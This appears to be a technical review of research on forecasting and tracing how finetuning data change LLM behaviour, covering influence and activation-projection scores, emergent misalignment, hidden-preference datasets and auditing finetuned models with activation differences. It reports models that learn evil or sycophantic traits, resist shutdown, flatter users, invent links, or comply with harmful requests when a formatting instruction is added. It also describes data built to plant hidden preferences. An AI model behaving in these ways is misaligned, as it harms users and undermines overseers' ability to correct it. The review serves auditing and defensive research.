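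Training moves activations against the gradient, so we can assume −**g** is proportional to the activation difference **a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y′*). Substituting this difference for −**g** gives the projection difference, and dropping the **a**(*x*, *y′*) term gives the vector filter.

The gradient **g** points towards higher loss and training moves the other way, so the score should be −**v** · **g**. If **v** = (1, 0) and **g** = (−0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.5, and training on the example should strengthen the trait. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their formula for ordinary influence but omit it from the one for Concept Influence. In their final step, they equate **g**, instead of −**g**, with the activation difference. The two slips cancel, so a positive projection difference does mean that training should strengthen the trait. But using the intermediate formula, **v**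 · **g**, with the actual loss gradient reverses the ranking.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the second approximation. The team finetuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow harmful data and compared the activations on prompts before and after. They then measured how well the shifts on the training prompts could reconstruct the shift on each evaluation prompt. The reconstruction was closer when the two kinds of prompt already overlapped in the original model's activation space. At layer 32, a curve based on that overlap explained 84% of the variation, against 3% for overlap with random directions. At layer 64, the last, it explained 26%. The team tried only three combinations of model, training data and questions, but we would expect this pattern if the shift carries over better to similar texts than to different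 ones.

The third approximation is more a plausibility argument than a derivation. The gradient **g** depends only on the training response, not on *y′*. It gives the direction to move the activations to make the response's next tokens more probable, whereas **a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y′*) compares the activations for two finished texts. The two may often point in similar directions, but one can't be derived algebraically from the other. The derivation makes the projection difference reasonable to try, but retraining experiments are needed to show whether it works.

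### Retraining after filtering

Kowal and colleagues ran such experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They used four datasets, each made up of half ordinary examples and half bad ones. The bad examples were biased and conspiratorial political opinions, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, and wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They trained a model on each mixture, scored every example with each method, removed a share of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, and retrained. An LLM judge then graded the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

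For Qwen and the evil trait, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture produced an evil score near 1, and the selected subset produced a score about ten times as high. A dataset can therefore seem almost harmless as a whole but contain a small subset that would be harmful to train on alone.

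Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The two projection methods also beat them on medical advice and opinions, but were much weaker on the GSM8K mistakes. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful examples, and the projection difference, though better than the filter, was less reliable than the influence-based methods. The derivation suggests a reason. Doubling a number that should be halved does not resemble evil text, so the model's activations need not lie far along an evil direction. Any effect on the model's character has to come from how the weight update affects the model on other texts, which the projection methods leave out.

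The ranking of the methods also depends on the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen is already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have said anyway helps. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than every method that uses a trait direction, and the plain vector filter did well. Finetuning Llama on insecure code caused no misalignment, so that dataset is no help in comparing the methods on Llama.

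The cost differs far more than the accuracy. These are the times for 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Requires a finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | No |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | Yes |

At these rates, scoring 100,000 examples would take 1.6 hours with the vector filter, 3.9 hours with the projection difference and 32.5 hours with Concept Influence. The last two rows exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian, which is substantial, so the real gap is wider.

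For forecasting, the last column matters more than the times. Kowal and colleagues drew the test answers for both gradient-based methods from the finetuned model. Concept Influence therefore helps find which examples caused a problem after one training run, so that a second run can leave them out. Only the two projection methods can be used before the first run.

Concept Influence can also show what the influential examples have in common. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, many of which people can label. For one test question about revenge, whose answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to features for historical oppression,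 conspiracy theories and criminality, though this comparison covers only one question. When Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples instead of single ones and retrained the model, the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score.

The four datasets above are artificial, and half of each is bad data, so Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, which contains more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees and is about 2 to 3% toxic. They finetuned a Qwen2 base model on the English part and measured its instruction following with MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

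| Training data | Evil score (0–100) | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5% that the vector filter ranked safest | 0.8 | 67 |

Keeping 5% of the data preserved the whole gain in ability and avoided most of the rise in the evil score. This is the most practical result in the paper, and it comes from the method that needs the least compute. However, the differences are small on a scale that runs to 100, and this result is the best of many combinations of method and data fraction. The evil score also rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on less, and the result should be compared with training on a random 5%.

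### Forecasts without a trait direction

All these tests rank rows within a dataset that somebody already suspects. Predicting whether an unfamiliar dataset will change a model is harder, and most of the direct evidence on this comes from methods related to the projection difference.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need a trait direction. They run the dataset through the model before finetuning, average the activation at each example's last token, and add a multiple of this average to the activations at every layer while the model answers questions. This is meant to make the model behave somewhat as if it had been finetuned on the data. They tested the method on text meant to give a model a hidden preference, after people and language models had removed anything that seemed related to the target of that preference. The results for Qwen3-14B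 are given below as the percentage of answers that name the target.

| Target | Untrained model | After finetuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

Two of the forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but misses almost all of the effect, and the New York forecast is in the wrong direction. Finetuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the drop had little to do with the hidden preference. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the text found anything in any of the four datasets, so even a rough signal would be useful.

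But these numbers are probably not true forecasts. The result depends heavily on the multiple of the average used, and Wang, Xu and colleagues report the best result over a range from 0 to 8. Someone with a new dataset would have no such result to guide their choice. The method also subtracts no baseline, so the added vector includes the offset common to all text. With the average doubled, 4 examples gave the same Reagan figure as 256, 17.6%. Perhaps every example carries the signal, or perhaps the effect comes from something shared by all text from this source. Averages from ordinary data would be a good control, but they are hard to interpret here because the table lists 0% for all of them, even for New York, which the untrained model names three times out of four.

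On safety, the method ranked the datasets incorrectly. Its two highest forecasts, unsafe answer rates of 47.3% and 52.1%, were for two sets of harmless instructions. After training, these two sets produced the lowest rates, 41.9% and 44.9%, and two sets of code produced higher ones. A forecast for the panda data took 449 seconds on one GPU, and finetuning took 2,519, so the forecast saved about 35 minutes. For a small dataset and a small model, a developer can train the model and test it instead.

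Zhang and colleagues also predict without naming a trait, but they predict which questions the finetuned model will answer harmfully. They took the model's activations on each evaluation question from before the narrow finetuning and measured how far they extended along 150 random directions. They then fitted a sparse linear regression from these 150 numbers to the harmlessness score of the finetuned model's answers to that question. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. Activations from the original chat model worked about as well as those from the pretrained model before any chat training. However, fitting the regression requires the finetuned model's scores on some of the questions, so the method can't make predictions for a dataset before anyone has trained on it. The results do show that a single number per dataset leaves a lot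 out, because the same training harms some answers far more than others. In one model finetuned on insecure code, the average harmlessness score was 74 on a question about making quick money and 99 on one about a dinner party.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues more generally that emergent misalignment can be predicted from how the original model represents the data. But it also reports a limit relevant to trait directions. Adding random tokens to a prompt or paraphrasing it changes how misaligned the answers are, and neither the direction that misaligned models tend to share nor a simple measure of distance predicted those changes.

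### Forecasters that only read the text

Activation scores should also be compared with predictions from language models that only read the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides a benchmark for such predictions, with 17 models, 32 finetuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that training will cause a statistically significant rise in that failure. The paper's own forecaster performed well above chance without access to the model being finetuned.

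Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched automatically for datasets of about 150 examples that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it act distressed or resist shutdown. They found 6,575. One dataset contained everyday questions that didn't mention distress, but the model finetuned on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

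Machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and guessed the effect. In 63% of trials they named a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because most of the datasets induce several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, but that figure overstates its skill. In 57% of trials it named the behaviour that the search had aimed for, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in the study happened to induce.

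Ye and colleagues mention Chen and colleagues' approach as one way to screen such data, but the contest they report is between people and language models. Testing the projection difference fairly on this collection would be useful. Most of the datasets (72%) had their effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, so much of the effect comes from the text, where a reader might spot it. Among the datasets that none of their three automatic readers got right, only 53% had their effect on all five. For these datasets, the effect seems to depend more on the particular model, so a score computed from that model's own activations might have an advantage. No method will get every dataset right, because some did not produce the same effect when Ye and colleagues simply trained on them again.

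Anyone running such a trial also has to decide what counts as the outcome. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. A forecast based on an evil direction could look wrong because the data made the model deceptive instead of cruel. Scoring the dataset on several directions addresses this with little extra work. Once the activations for the responses are saved, each additional trait takes about 100 generated answers to make the direction and one dot product per example to apply it.

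## Tracing a learned behaviour to individual preference pairs

A developer who notices an unwanted behaviour after preference training has examples of it but doesn't know which of several hundred thousand pairs taught it. Xiao and Aranguri studied such a case in OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released both the preference data and the checkpoint from just before DPO. This let them edit the data, repeat the training and measure whether the behaviour became rarer.

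### Behaviour vectors and datapoint vectors

The method represents a change in the model's behaviour and a training pair as vectors in the same activation space. For a prompt *p*, let *r*_old be the response of the checkpoint before DPO and *r*_new the response of the model after DPO. Writing **ā** for the average activation over a response's tokens, the behaviour vector is

$$\mathbf{b}(p) = \bar{\mathbf{a}}(p, r_{\text{new}}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(p, r_{\text{old}}).$$

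A training pair with prompt *q*, accepted response *r*⁺ and rejected response *r*⁻ has the datapoint vector

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}(q, r^{+}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(q, r^{-}).$$

All four averages come from the checkpoint before DPO. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of **b** and **d**. A high score means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's new answer differs from its old one, so training on the pair should encourage the change. A strongly negative score means training on the pair should discourage it. Only retraining can show whether the score is right, and the same is true of the projection difference, which Kowal and colleagues derive as a rough approximation to influence.

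Using cosine instead of projection can change the ranking. Suppose **b** points along (0.6, 0.8), and two pairs have datapoint vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 0). The first pair has the higher cosine (1.0 versus 0.6), but the second has the larger projection (3.6 versus 1.0). Cosine favours pairs whose responses differ in little besides the behaviour, while projection favours pairs whose responses differ a lot, even if most of the difference is unrelated to the behaviour.

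### Clustering prompts and pairs

The same scores can help find behaviours that nobody has specified. Xiao and Aranguri took random user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and random pairs from the DPO data. They computed a behaviour vector for each prompt and a datapoint vector for each pair, this time joining the activations from all layers into one vector. The cosines between the behaviour vectors and the datapoint vectors form a matrix with a row for every prompt and a column for every pair. An invented corner of it might look like this.

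| Prompt and change in the answer | Pair that prefers compliance to refusal | Pair that prefers refusal to compliance | Pair that prefers a long reply to a short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: the model used to refuse and now complies | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| "Hello": the reply is now longer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

They then reordered the rows and columns with Ward's method, a standard clustering procedure. It starts with each row in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups. This puts prompts with similar scores across the training pairs next to each other. Applied to the columns, the same procedure puts similar pairs side by side.

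Four blocks stood out in a matrix built from 350 prompts and 350 pairs. One linked prompts where the model had started bolding headings to pairs that favoured bold headings. Another linked short greetings to pairs that favoured wordier replies. In the third, harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but now answered scored positively against pairs whose accepted response complied and whose rejected response refused. In the fourth, the same requests scored negatively against pairs whose accepted response was the refusal.

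To interpret a block of similar numbers, someone has to read the prompts and pairs in it, guess what they share, decide whether it matters and design a separate measurement. Xiao and Aranguri did this for the two stylistic blocks. Over 500 prompts, the number of bold markers per answer had risen from about 1.1 to 6.1, and replies to greetings had grown from about 20 tokens to 34. They also reviewed eight 500-by-500 matrices by hand and found the same blocks. In OLMo 3, a similar matrix pointed to harmful role-play requests, and the rate of harmful answers to those prompts had risen from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO.

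A random sample of 500 pairs reveals only common patterns. If 100 of the 378,341 pairs taught some rare behaviour, the sample would contain 0.13 of them on average, and usually none.

According to the paper, clustering surfaced the behaviour it studies, but Xiao and Aranguri claim less for clustering on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works. They explain there that they first noticed the behaviour in LMSYS prompts that share a very specific format. The harmful block mixes such prompts with ordinary harmful requests, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found the behaviour again. The matrix showed that DPO had made the model more willing to comply, but people worked out what triggered the behaviour.

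### Compliance when a formatting instruction is present

Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refuses nearly all the harmful requests in the study. After DPO, it still refuses most of them when they stand alone, but complies more often if the user adds a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance. Safety tests that use only plain harmful requests would miss it. Nobody planted the behaviour, which makes OLMo 2 7B a more realistic test case than a model narrowly finetuned to misbehave.

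To measure it, they took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100, and answers rated above 50 counted as harmful. On average, 7.63% of answers were harmful, but the model complied 95% of the time with one request to spread false information about a competitor. The average rate was 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of 500 answers.

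The behaviour vector came from other prompts. A Grok model wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers per request from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests for which GPT-5-mini rated answers above zero only when they came from the DPO model with the instruction present. They then averaged the 150 behaviour vectors at layer 20 into a single vector, or "probe", and ranked the training data against it.

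They chose the layer by steering. Adding twice this vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised its harmful rate from 0 to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed it on the same requests without one. They take this to mean that the vector is specific to the behaviour. It could also increase compliance in general, with the effect appearing first on prompts where the model is already closer to complying. When they took the new response's activations from the DPO model instead, the vector was nearly parallel (cosines of 0.89 to 0.96 across layers) but raised the rate to only 19%. The steering tests used the same 120 prompts as the final evaluation, which may make the chosen layer's results look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

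The highest-ranked pairs mostly have prompts that ask for something harmful or explicit, often in a specified tone and format. The accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses. The lowest-ranked pairs reverse this. Xiao and Aranguri regard many of the top pairs as mislabelled, but whether they are depends partly on what a developer wants the model to refuse. In one of the top five, the accepted response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In one of the bottom five, the accepted response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and many developers would call that refusal too cautious.

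### Removing pairs and swapping labels

To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 top-ranked pairs (0.8%, 3.2% or 7.9% of the data) and ran DPO again from the earlier checkpoint. In separate runs, they kept these pairs but swapped their accepted and rejected responses.

They compared the activation ranking with two other rankings, one from LESS and one from an LLM judge. LESS, a gradient method, scores a training pair by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of example pairs, which they built from the same 150 requests. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of both responses in every pair, and the pair's score was the accepted response's rating minus the rejected one's. The harmful-response rates after retraining are in percent, and the rate for the unedited data was 7.63%.

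| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

The activation method gives the lowest rate in both 30,000-pair columns. Removing the pairs it found cut the rate by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. This is good causal evidence that those pairs helped to teach the behaviour, because removing as many random pairs left the rate at 6.67%. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate to 4.96%, so part of the 78% fall is not specific to the ranking.

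With 3,000 removals, the activation method is clearly the weakest of the three. The LLM judge more than halved the rate by removing less than 1% of the data, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants to delete as little as possible. The judge may have had a small advantage, because GPT-5-mini also graded the retrained models.

Swapping 12,000 labels chosen by the activation method barely helped. The result, 6.33%, was worse than the result of swapping 12,000 at random. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of pairs must be corrected to overcome the noise, but LESS reached 2.57% with the same number of swaps, so this can't be the whole explanation.

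Some of these differences may be due to chance. The confidence intervals, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points either side, come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The three random removals suggest how large that variation is, as their results range from 6.67% to 8.18% with no clear trend. I wouldn't rank the two methods based on the activation method's 0.75-point lead over the judge at 30,000 removals, but the judge's 1.65-point lead at 3,000 removals is harder to dismiss.

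LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removals. If this isn't chance, the extra 18,000 pairs must have included many that taught the model to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri hypothesise that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs less like the examples, while activation similarity still tracks meaning. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that gradient similarity depends more on the format of an answer than on the content of the task, and that LESS favours examples in the same format. LESS might therefore have ranked the relevant pairs first, followed by pairs that were similar only in format. However, this finding is about selecting instruction-tuning data and may not apply to DPO.

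### What the edits did to the model's abilities

Removing pairs did little damage. After the removal of 30,000 pairs chosen by activation, the model scored 72.9% on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, against 72.5% with all the data. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it scored 71.7% against 70.9%. It refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 6.8%, but removing pairs at random raised the rate almost as much, to 8.8%.

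Swapping 30,000 labels did more damage, lowering the GSM8K score to 68.2% and raising XSTest refusals to 11.2%. Random swaps gave 68.5% and 10.8%, so most of the damage seems to come from reversing so many preferences, whichever pairs they are.

### Costs and source models

Ranking all 378,341 pairs with the activation method took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU, or $30. LESS took 128 hours, or $320, and the LLM judge cost $500. Xiao and Aranguri put the activation method at a tenth of the cost of its rivals "once the probe is trained", which leaves out the cost of training the probe. For that, GPT-5-mini has to grade 3.2 million answers, 100 to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the instruction and from both checkpoints. The LLM judge needed about 757,000 ratings to rank the pairs. At the same price per rating, grading the 3.2 million answers would cost about $2,100, though many are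 short refusals and would cost less.

LESS used the same 150 requests, so it has the same overhead. The LLM judge needs none of them, so it could take fewer resources overall for a single behaviour that is easy to describe. The activation method's advantage grows when someone already has examples of the behaviour. It also grows when they want to trace several behaviours, because the method computes the datapoint vectors only once.

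The ranking can also show which of the 20 language models that wrote the responses contributed most to the problem. For each model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its accepted responses fell in the top 3,000 pairs. InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest share, at 1.87%, compared with the 0.79% that an even spread would give. They then removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four worst models, and retrained. One variant of the activation method scores each pair by its best match among the 150 separate behaviour vectors instead of its match with their average.

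| Ranking that chose the four models | Accepted responses from those models | Harmful rate after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, average vector | 99,004 | 2.33 |
| Activation, best match of 150 | 92,622 | 1.17 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 49,159 | 3.28 |
| LLM judge | 32,099 | 3.03 |

The lowest rate in the study, 1.17%, is an 85% reduction, with no loss on GSM8K. But it required removing at least a quarter of the dataset, and the two activation rankings removed far more data than the others. No control removes four random models, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right models to remove. Dropping whole sources is still attractive for developers who are assembling a new dataset and can replace the lost pairs.

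### Other behaviours and other models

Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to test only one behaviour, in one model family. A full test requires the training data, the checkpoint from before DPO and a way to repeat the training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) publishes all three for its OLMo models, but most developers of open models don't.

The choice of behaviour may matter even more than the choice of model. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a LoRA on about 25,000 examples from OLMo 3's supervised finetuning data and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours this worked no better than removing examples at random. The exception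 was refusal, which is also the behaviour that changes in Xiao and Aranguri's case. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not make the model use bold less often either. The bold-heading block in OLMo 2's matrix may therefore correctly describe what the model learned without providing a way to prevent it.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had picked up many of these habits before supervised finetuning, and that almost any chat data brings them out. Their work doesn't directly test Xiao and Aranguri's method, because supervised data have no rejected responses. Their simplest activation score instead compares each document's activations before and after finetuning. They also tried their methods on an easier problem, a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. After training on the whole mixture, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.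 Removing 6,000 examples reduced this to 13.9% when they chose the examples at random, 6.1% when they used the activation score, 2.7% with a classifier trained on activations, and zero with an LLM judge.

Another objection, raised in *Where do LLM values come from*, is that some pair will rank highest for any behaviour, and the ranking doesn't explain why pairs favouring the opposite behaviour failed to prevent it. For example, DPO made OLMo 3 more willing to validate a user's psychosis. The top pair for this change favoured compliance, but the bottom pair favoured refusal. Retraining shows that the top pairs contribute to the change, but it doesn't explain why they outweigh the opposing pairs.

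Averaging over the whole dataset might show which side has the stronger effect. The same work took the average difference in activations (accepted minus rejected), projected it onto vectors for a large set of values, and used the results to predict which values DPO would strengthen. The predictions were better than chance, and using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. Much of their success may come from a general shift in how readily the model refuses, and the write-up describes the overall results as "somewhat inconclusive".

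*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) replaces the behaviour vector with features from a sparse autoencoder. The method tests which features differ significantly between accepted and rejected responses, so it needs neither an example of the behaviour nor a trained model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the results on the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. It reports an R² of 0.9 between the predicted and learned changes, but Goodfire is building the technique into a product it sells, so an independent replication would be useful. The analysis again found pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. It also found that DPO taught the model to invent web links and to flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics. Goodfire's interventions restored the refusals but only partly reduced the invented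 links and the flattery.

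## Reading an unknown training set from the finetuned model

Someone who downloads a finetuned model often gets its weights without the training data, so they have no preference pairs to rank. If the original model is also public, the Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* can still give them an idea of what the data were about.

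### Five average differences

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take 10,000 texts from a general web corpus, without selecting for any topic.
2. Run the original and the finetuned model on the same texts, and record the activations after the middle layer.
3. At each token, subtract the original model's activation from the finetuned model's.
4. Average these differences over the texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. The result is five vectors, $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_0$ to $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_4$.

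This takes very little computing because each model processes only the first five tokens of each of the 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens in all. For some models, every input starts with the same beginning-of-text marker. The activation at that marker is identical for all the texts, so one text would be enough for that position. At the other positions, the average mostly keeps the part of the change that occurs whatever the text is about.

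Finetuning on cake recipes alters the activations even on the third word of a news article, probably because of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context.

### Turning a vector into words

The simplest way to read the vector is the logit lens. A transformer normally produces its next-token probabilities by normalising the activation after the last layer and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix *W*, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the difference from the middle layer:

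$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j)\big).$$

Suppose the normalised difference is (1, 2), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "cake" and (1, −1) for "court". The scores are 3 and −1, so "cake" gets the higher probability. However, the vector skips the second half of the network. A middle layer may represent cakes along a different direction from the one that makes the last layer output "cake". If so, the logit lens returns unrelated words.

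Patchscope passes the vector through those remaining layers. It gives the finetuned model a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. At the middle layer, Patchscope replaces the question mark's activation with the difference vector. The model's most probable next tokens are then used to describe the vector.

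The length of the inserted vector matters because the later layers add their own updates to it. Patchscope therefore inserts

$$\lambda\,\eta\,\frac{\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j}{\lVert\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j\rVert},$$

where *η* is the average length of the finetuned model's activations at that layer and *λ* is a scale to choose. If activations have an average length of 50 and the difference has a length of 5, then *λ* = 1 means multiplying the difference by 10. A language model acts as a grader and selects the value of *λ* with the best results. The words in the prompt can also leak into the results, so the method uses three prompts with different words and keeps only tokens that are among the 16,384 most probable under all three.

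The third way is steering, which adds a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. This exaggerates whatever finetuning did. A binary search finds the largest multiple at which GPT-5-nano still judges the answers coherent.

One test model was Gemma 3 1B, finetuned on documents that present false baking advice as fact. Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52%, and the other top tokens included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a heading for a cake-baking method.

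Another was a Qwen2.5-7B student that had acquired a preference for cats from finetuning on lists of numbers. The top token was an arrow, with a probability of 95%. All three prompts contain arrows, so keeping only the shared tokens can't remove it. But "cat" ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. The steered model answered the request for a joke with a "cozy cat coffee".

### Tests on 33 finetuned models

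The team tested the lens on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The organisms fall into four kinds, each with its own grading rubric.

| Kind | Number | What a description needs for grade 2 | What it needs for the highest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts from synthetic documents | 20 | The core topic, such as cake baking | Specific claims, such as baking at 450°F |
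| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Either the topic or the fact that the advice is bad | Both, plus the exact training data and the broader misalignment |
| Taboo word (the model gives hints about a word it must not say) | 6 | Something roughly related to the word | The guessing game and the exact word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Partial information about the preference | That the model loves cats |

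Before using these rubrics, the team checked the word lists. GPT-5-mini received a description of the training objective and the 100 most frequent tokens in the finetuning data, excluding common English tokens. It then judged which of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant. The average share of relevant tokens ranged from 20% to 80% across organism types and models, and Patchscope did better than the logit lens.

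These percentages come from the most informative position for each model, which an auditor couldn't identify without already knowing the answer. To check whether the subtraction helped, the team also applied Patchscope to the average activations of the original and finetuned models separately. They excluded one false-fact topic about code comments from this comparison because Patchscope returned many coding tokens at the beginning-of-text marker, which inflated the relevance scores.

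To test steering, they used a separate model to turn each text into a vector representing its meaning, and compared these vectors by cosine similarity. The steered answers were very similar to the finetuning data, even though the prompts were unrelated to its topic. They left out the cat model because its finetuning data are lists of numbers, which text about cats doesn't resemble.

### The interpretability agent

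A list of 20 words is useful only if someone can work out the training objective from it. To test this without relying on the researchers' interpretations, the team gave an agent, GPT-5, the logit lens and Patchscope results for all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 chat prompts. They told it to form hypotheses, test them by questioning the models and write a detailed description of the finetuning objective. They also warned it that the behaviour might be subtle or hidden, but gave no hint about the topic.

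An interaction is one prompt sent to both the original and the finetuned model, and the interaction budget limits how many each agent gets. The agents without the lens received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, so they had responses to examine even with a budget of zero. GPT-5-mini, which had the true objective and the rubric, graded the descriptions from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. The team ran each agent five times per organism and averaged the grades.

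| Agent | Interactions | Organisms with grade 2 or more | Organisms with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the lens and asked no questions did far better than one that asked 50 questions without it. This makes sense for a narrow false fact about cakes, because 50 general questions may never touch on the subject, whereas steering makes the model write about it.

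The advantage varied between the four kinds. On the taboo-word models, agents without the lens did very well, because these models openly tell users that they are playing a guessing game. On the emergent misalignment models, the lens alone reliably detected misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of six cases. The lens alone also identified the cat model's preference.

### Topics, details and graders

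With the lens and five interactions, the agent reached grade 2 for 30 of the 33 organisms but grade 4 for only 10, so it recovered the broad topic far more often than the details. This difference matters most for the 20 organisms trained on false facts. Saying that the cake model was trained on baking advice would earn a 2, even without mentioning that the advice is wrong. The agent described the Gemma cake model as trained on technical culinary instruction with scientific terminology, and this description received a 3. An auditor would still have to find out which claims the model had learned and check whether they were true.

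A high grade doesn't always mean that the agent described the training data correctly, either. It described the cat model as "finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content" and received a 5. The model had learned a preference for cats, so the lens had helped the agent identify the trait, but the training data contained only numbers. This result comes from a single model, which the team chose because it was the only open one with a reliable preference, and there is some dispute about how far it extends to other subliminally trained students.

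Because the rubrics differ, a score of 2 means something different for a taboo word than for a false fact. The overall percentages depend on the mix of organisms, and could have been quite different in a set with fewer false facts. The paper's claim that the lens makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details comes from dividing 30% by 1%. The 1% can't be a share of organisms, because one organism out of 33 would be 3%. It may be a share of individual runs. The 1% is so small that one or two more successes without the lens would change the ratio a great deal.

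Language models also chose the Patchscope scale, judged whether steered text was coherent, decided which tokens were relevant and graded the final descriptions. The team repeated the agent test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as additional graders. In a statistical model of all these grades, access to the lens had the largest positive effect, and the choice of agent or grader made no clear difference. The result therefore probably does not depend on one grader's quirks, although different language models may make similar mistakes.

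All 33 models had a narrow training objective to find, so the grades don't measure how often an agent with the lens would report one that isn't there. An agent that is told finetuning has changed a model, and is given a list of odd words, has a strong incentive to make up an explanation.

### Later tokens and a more distant baseline

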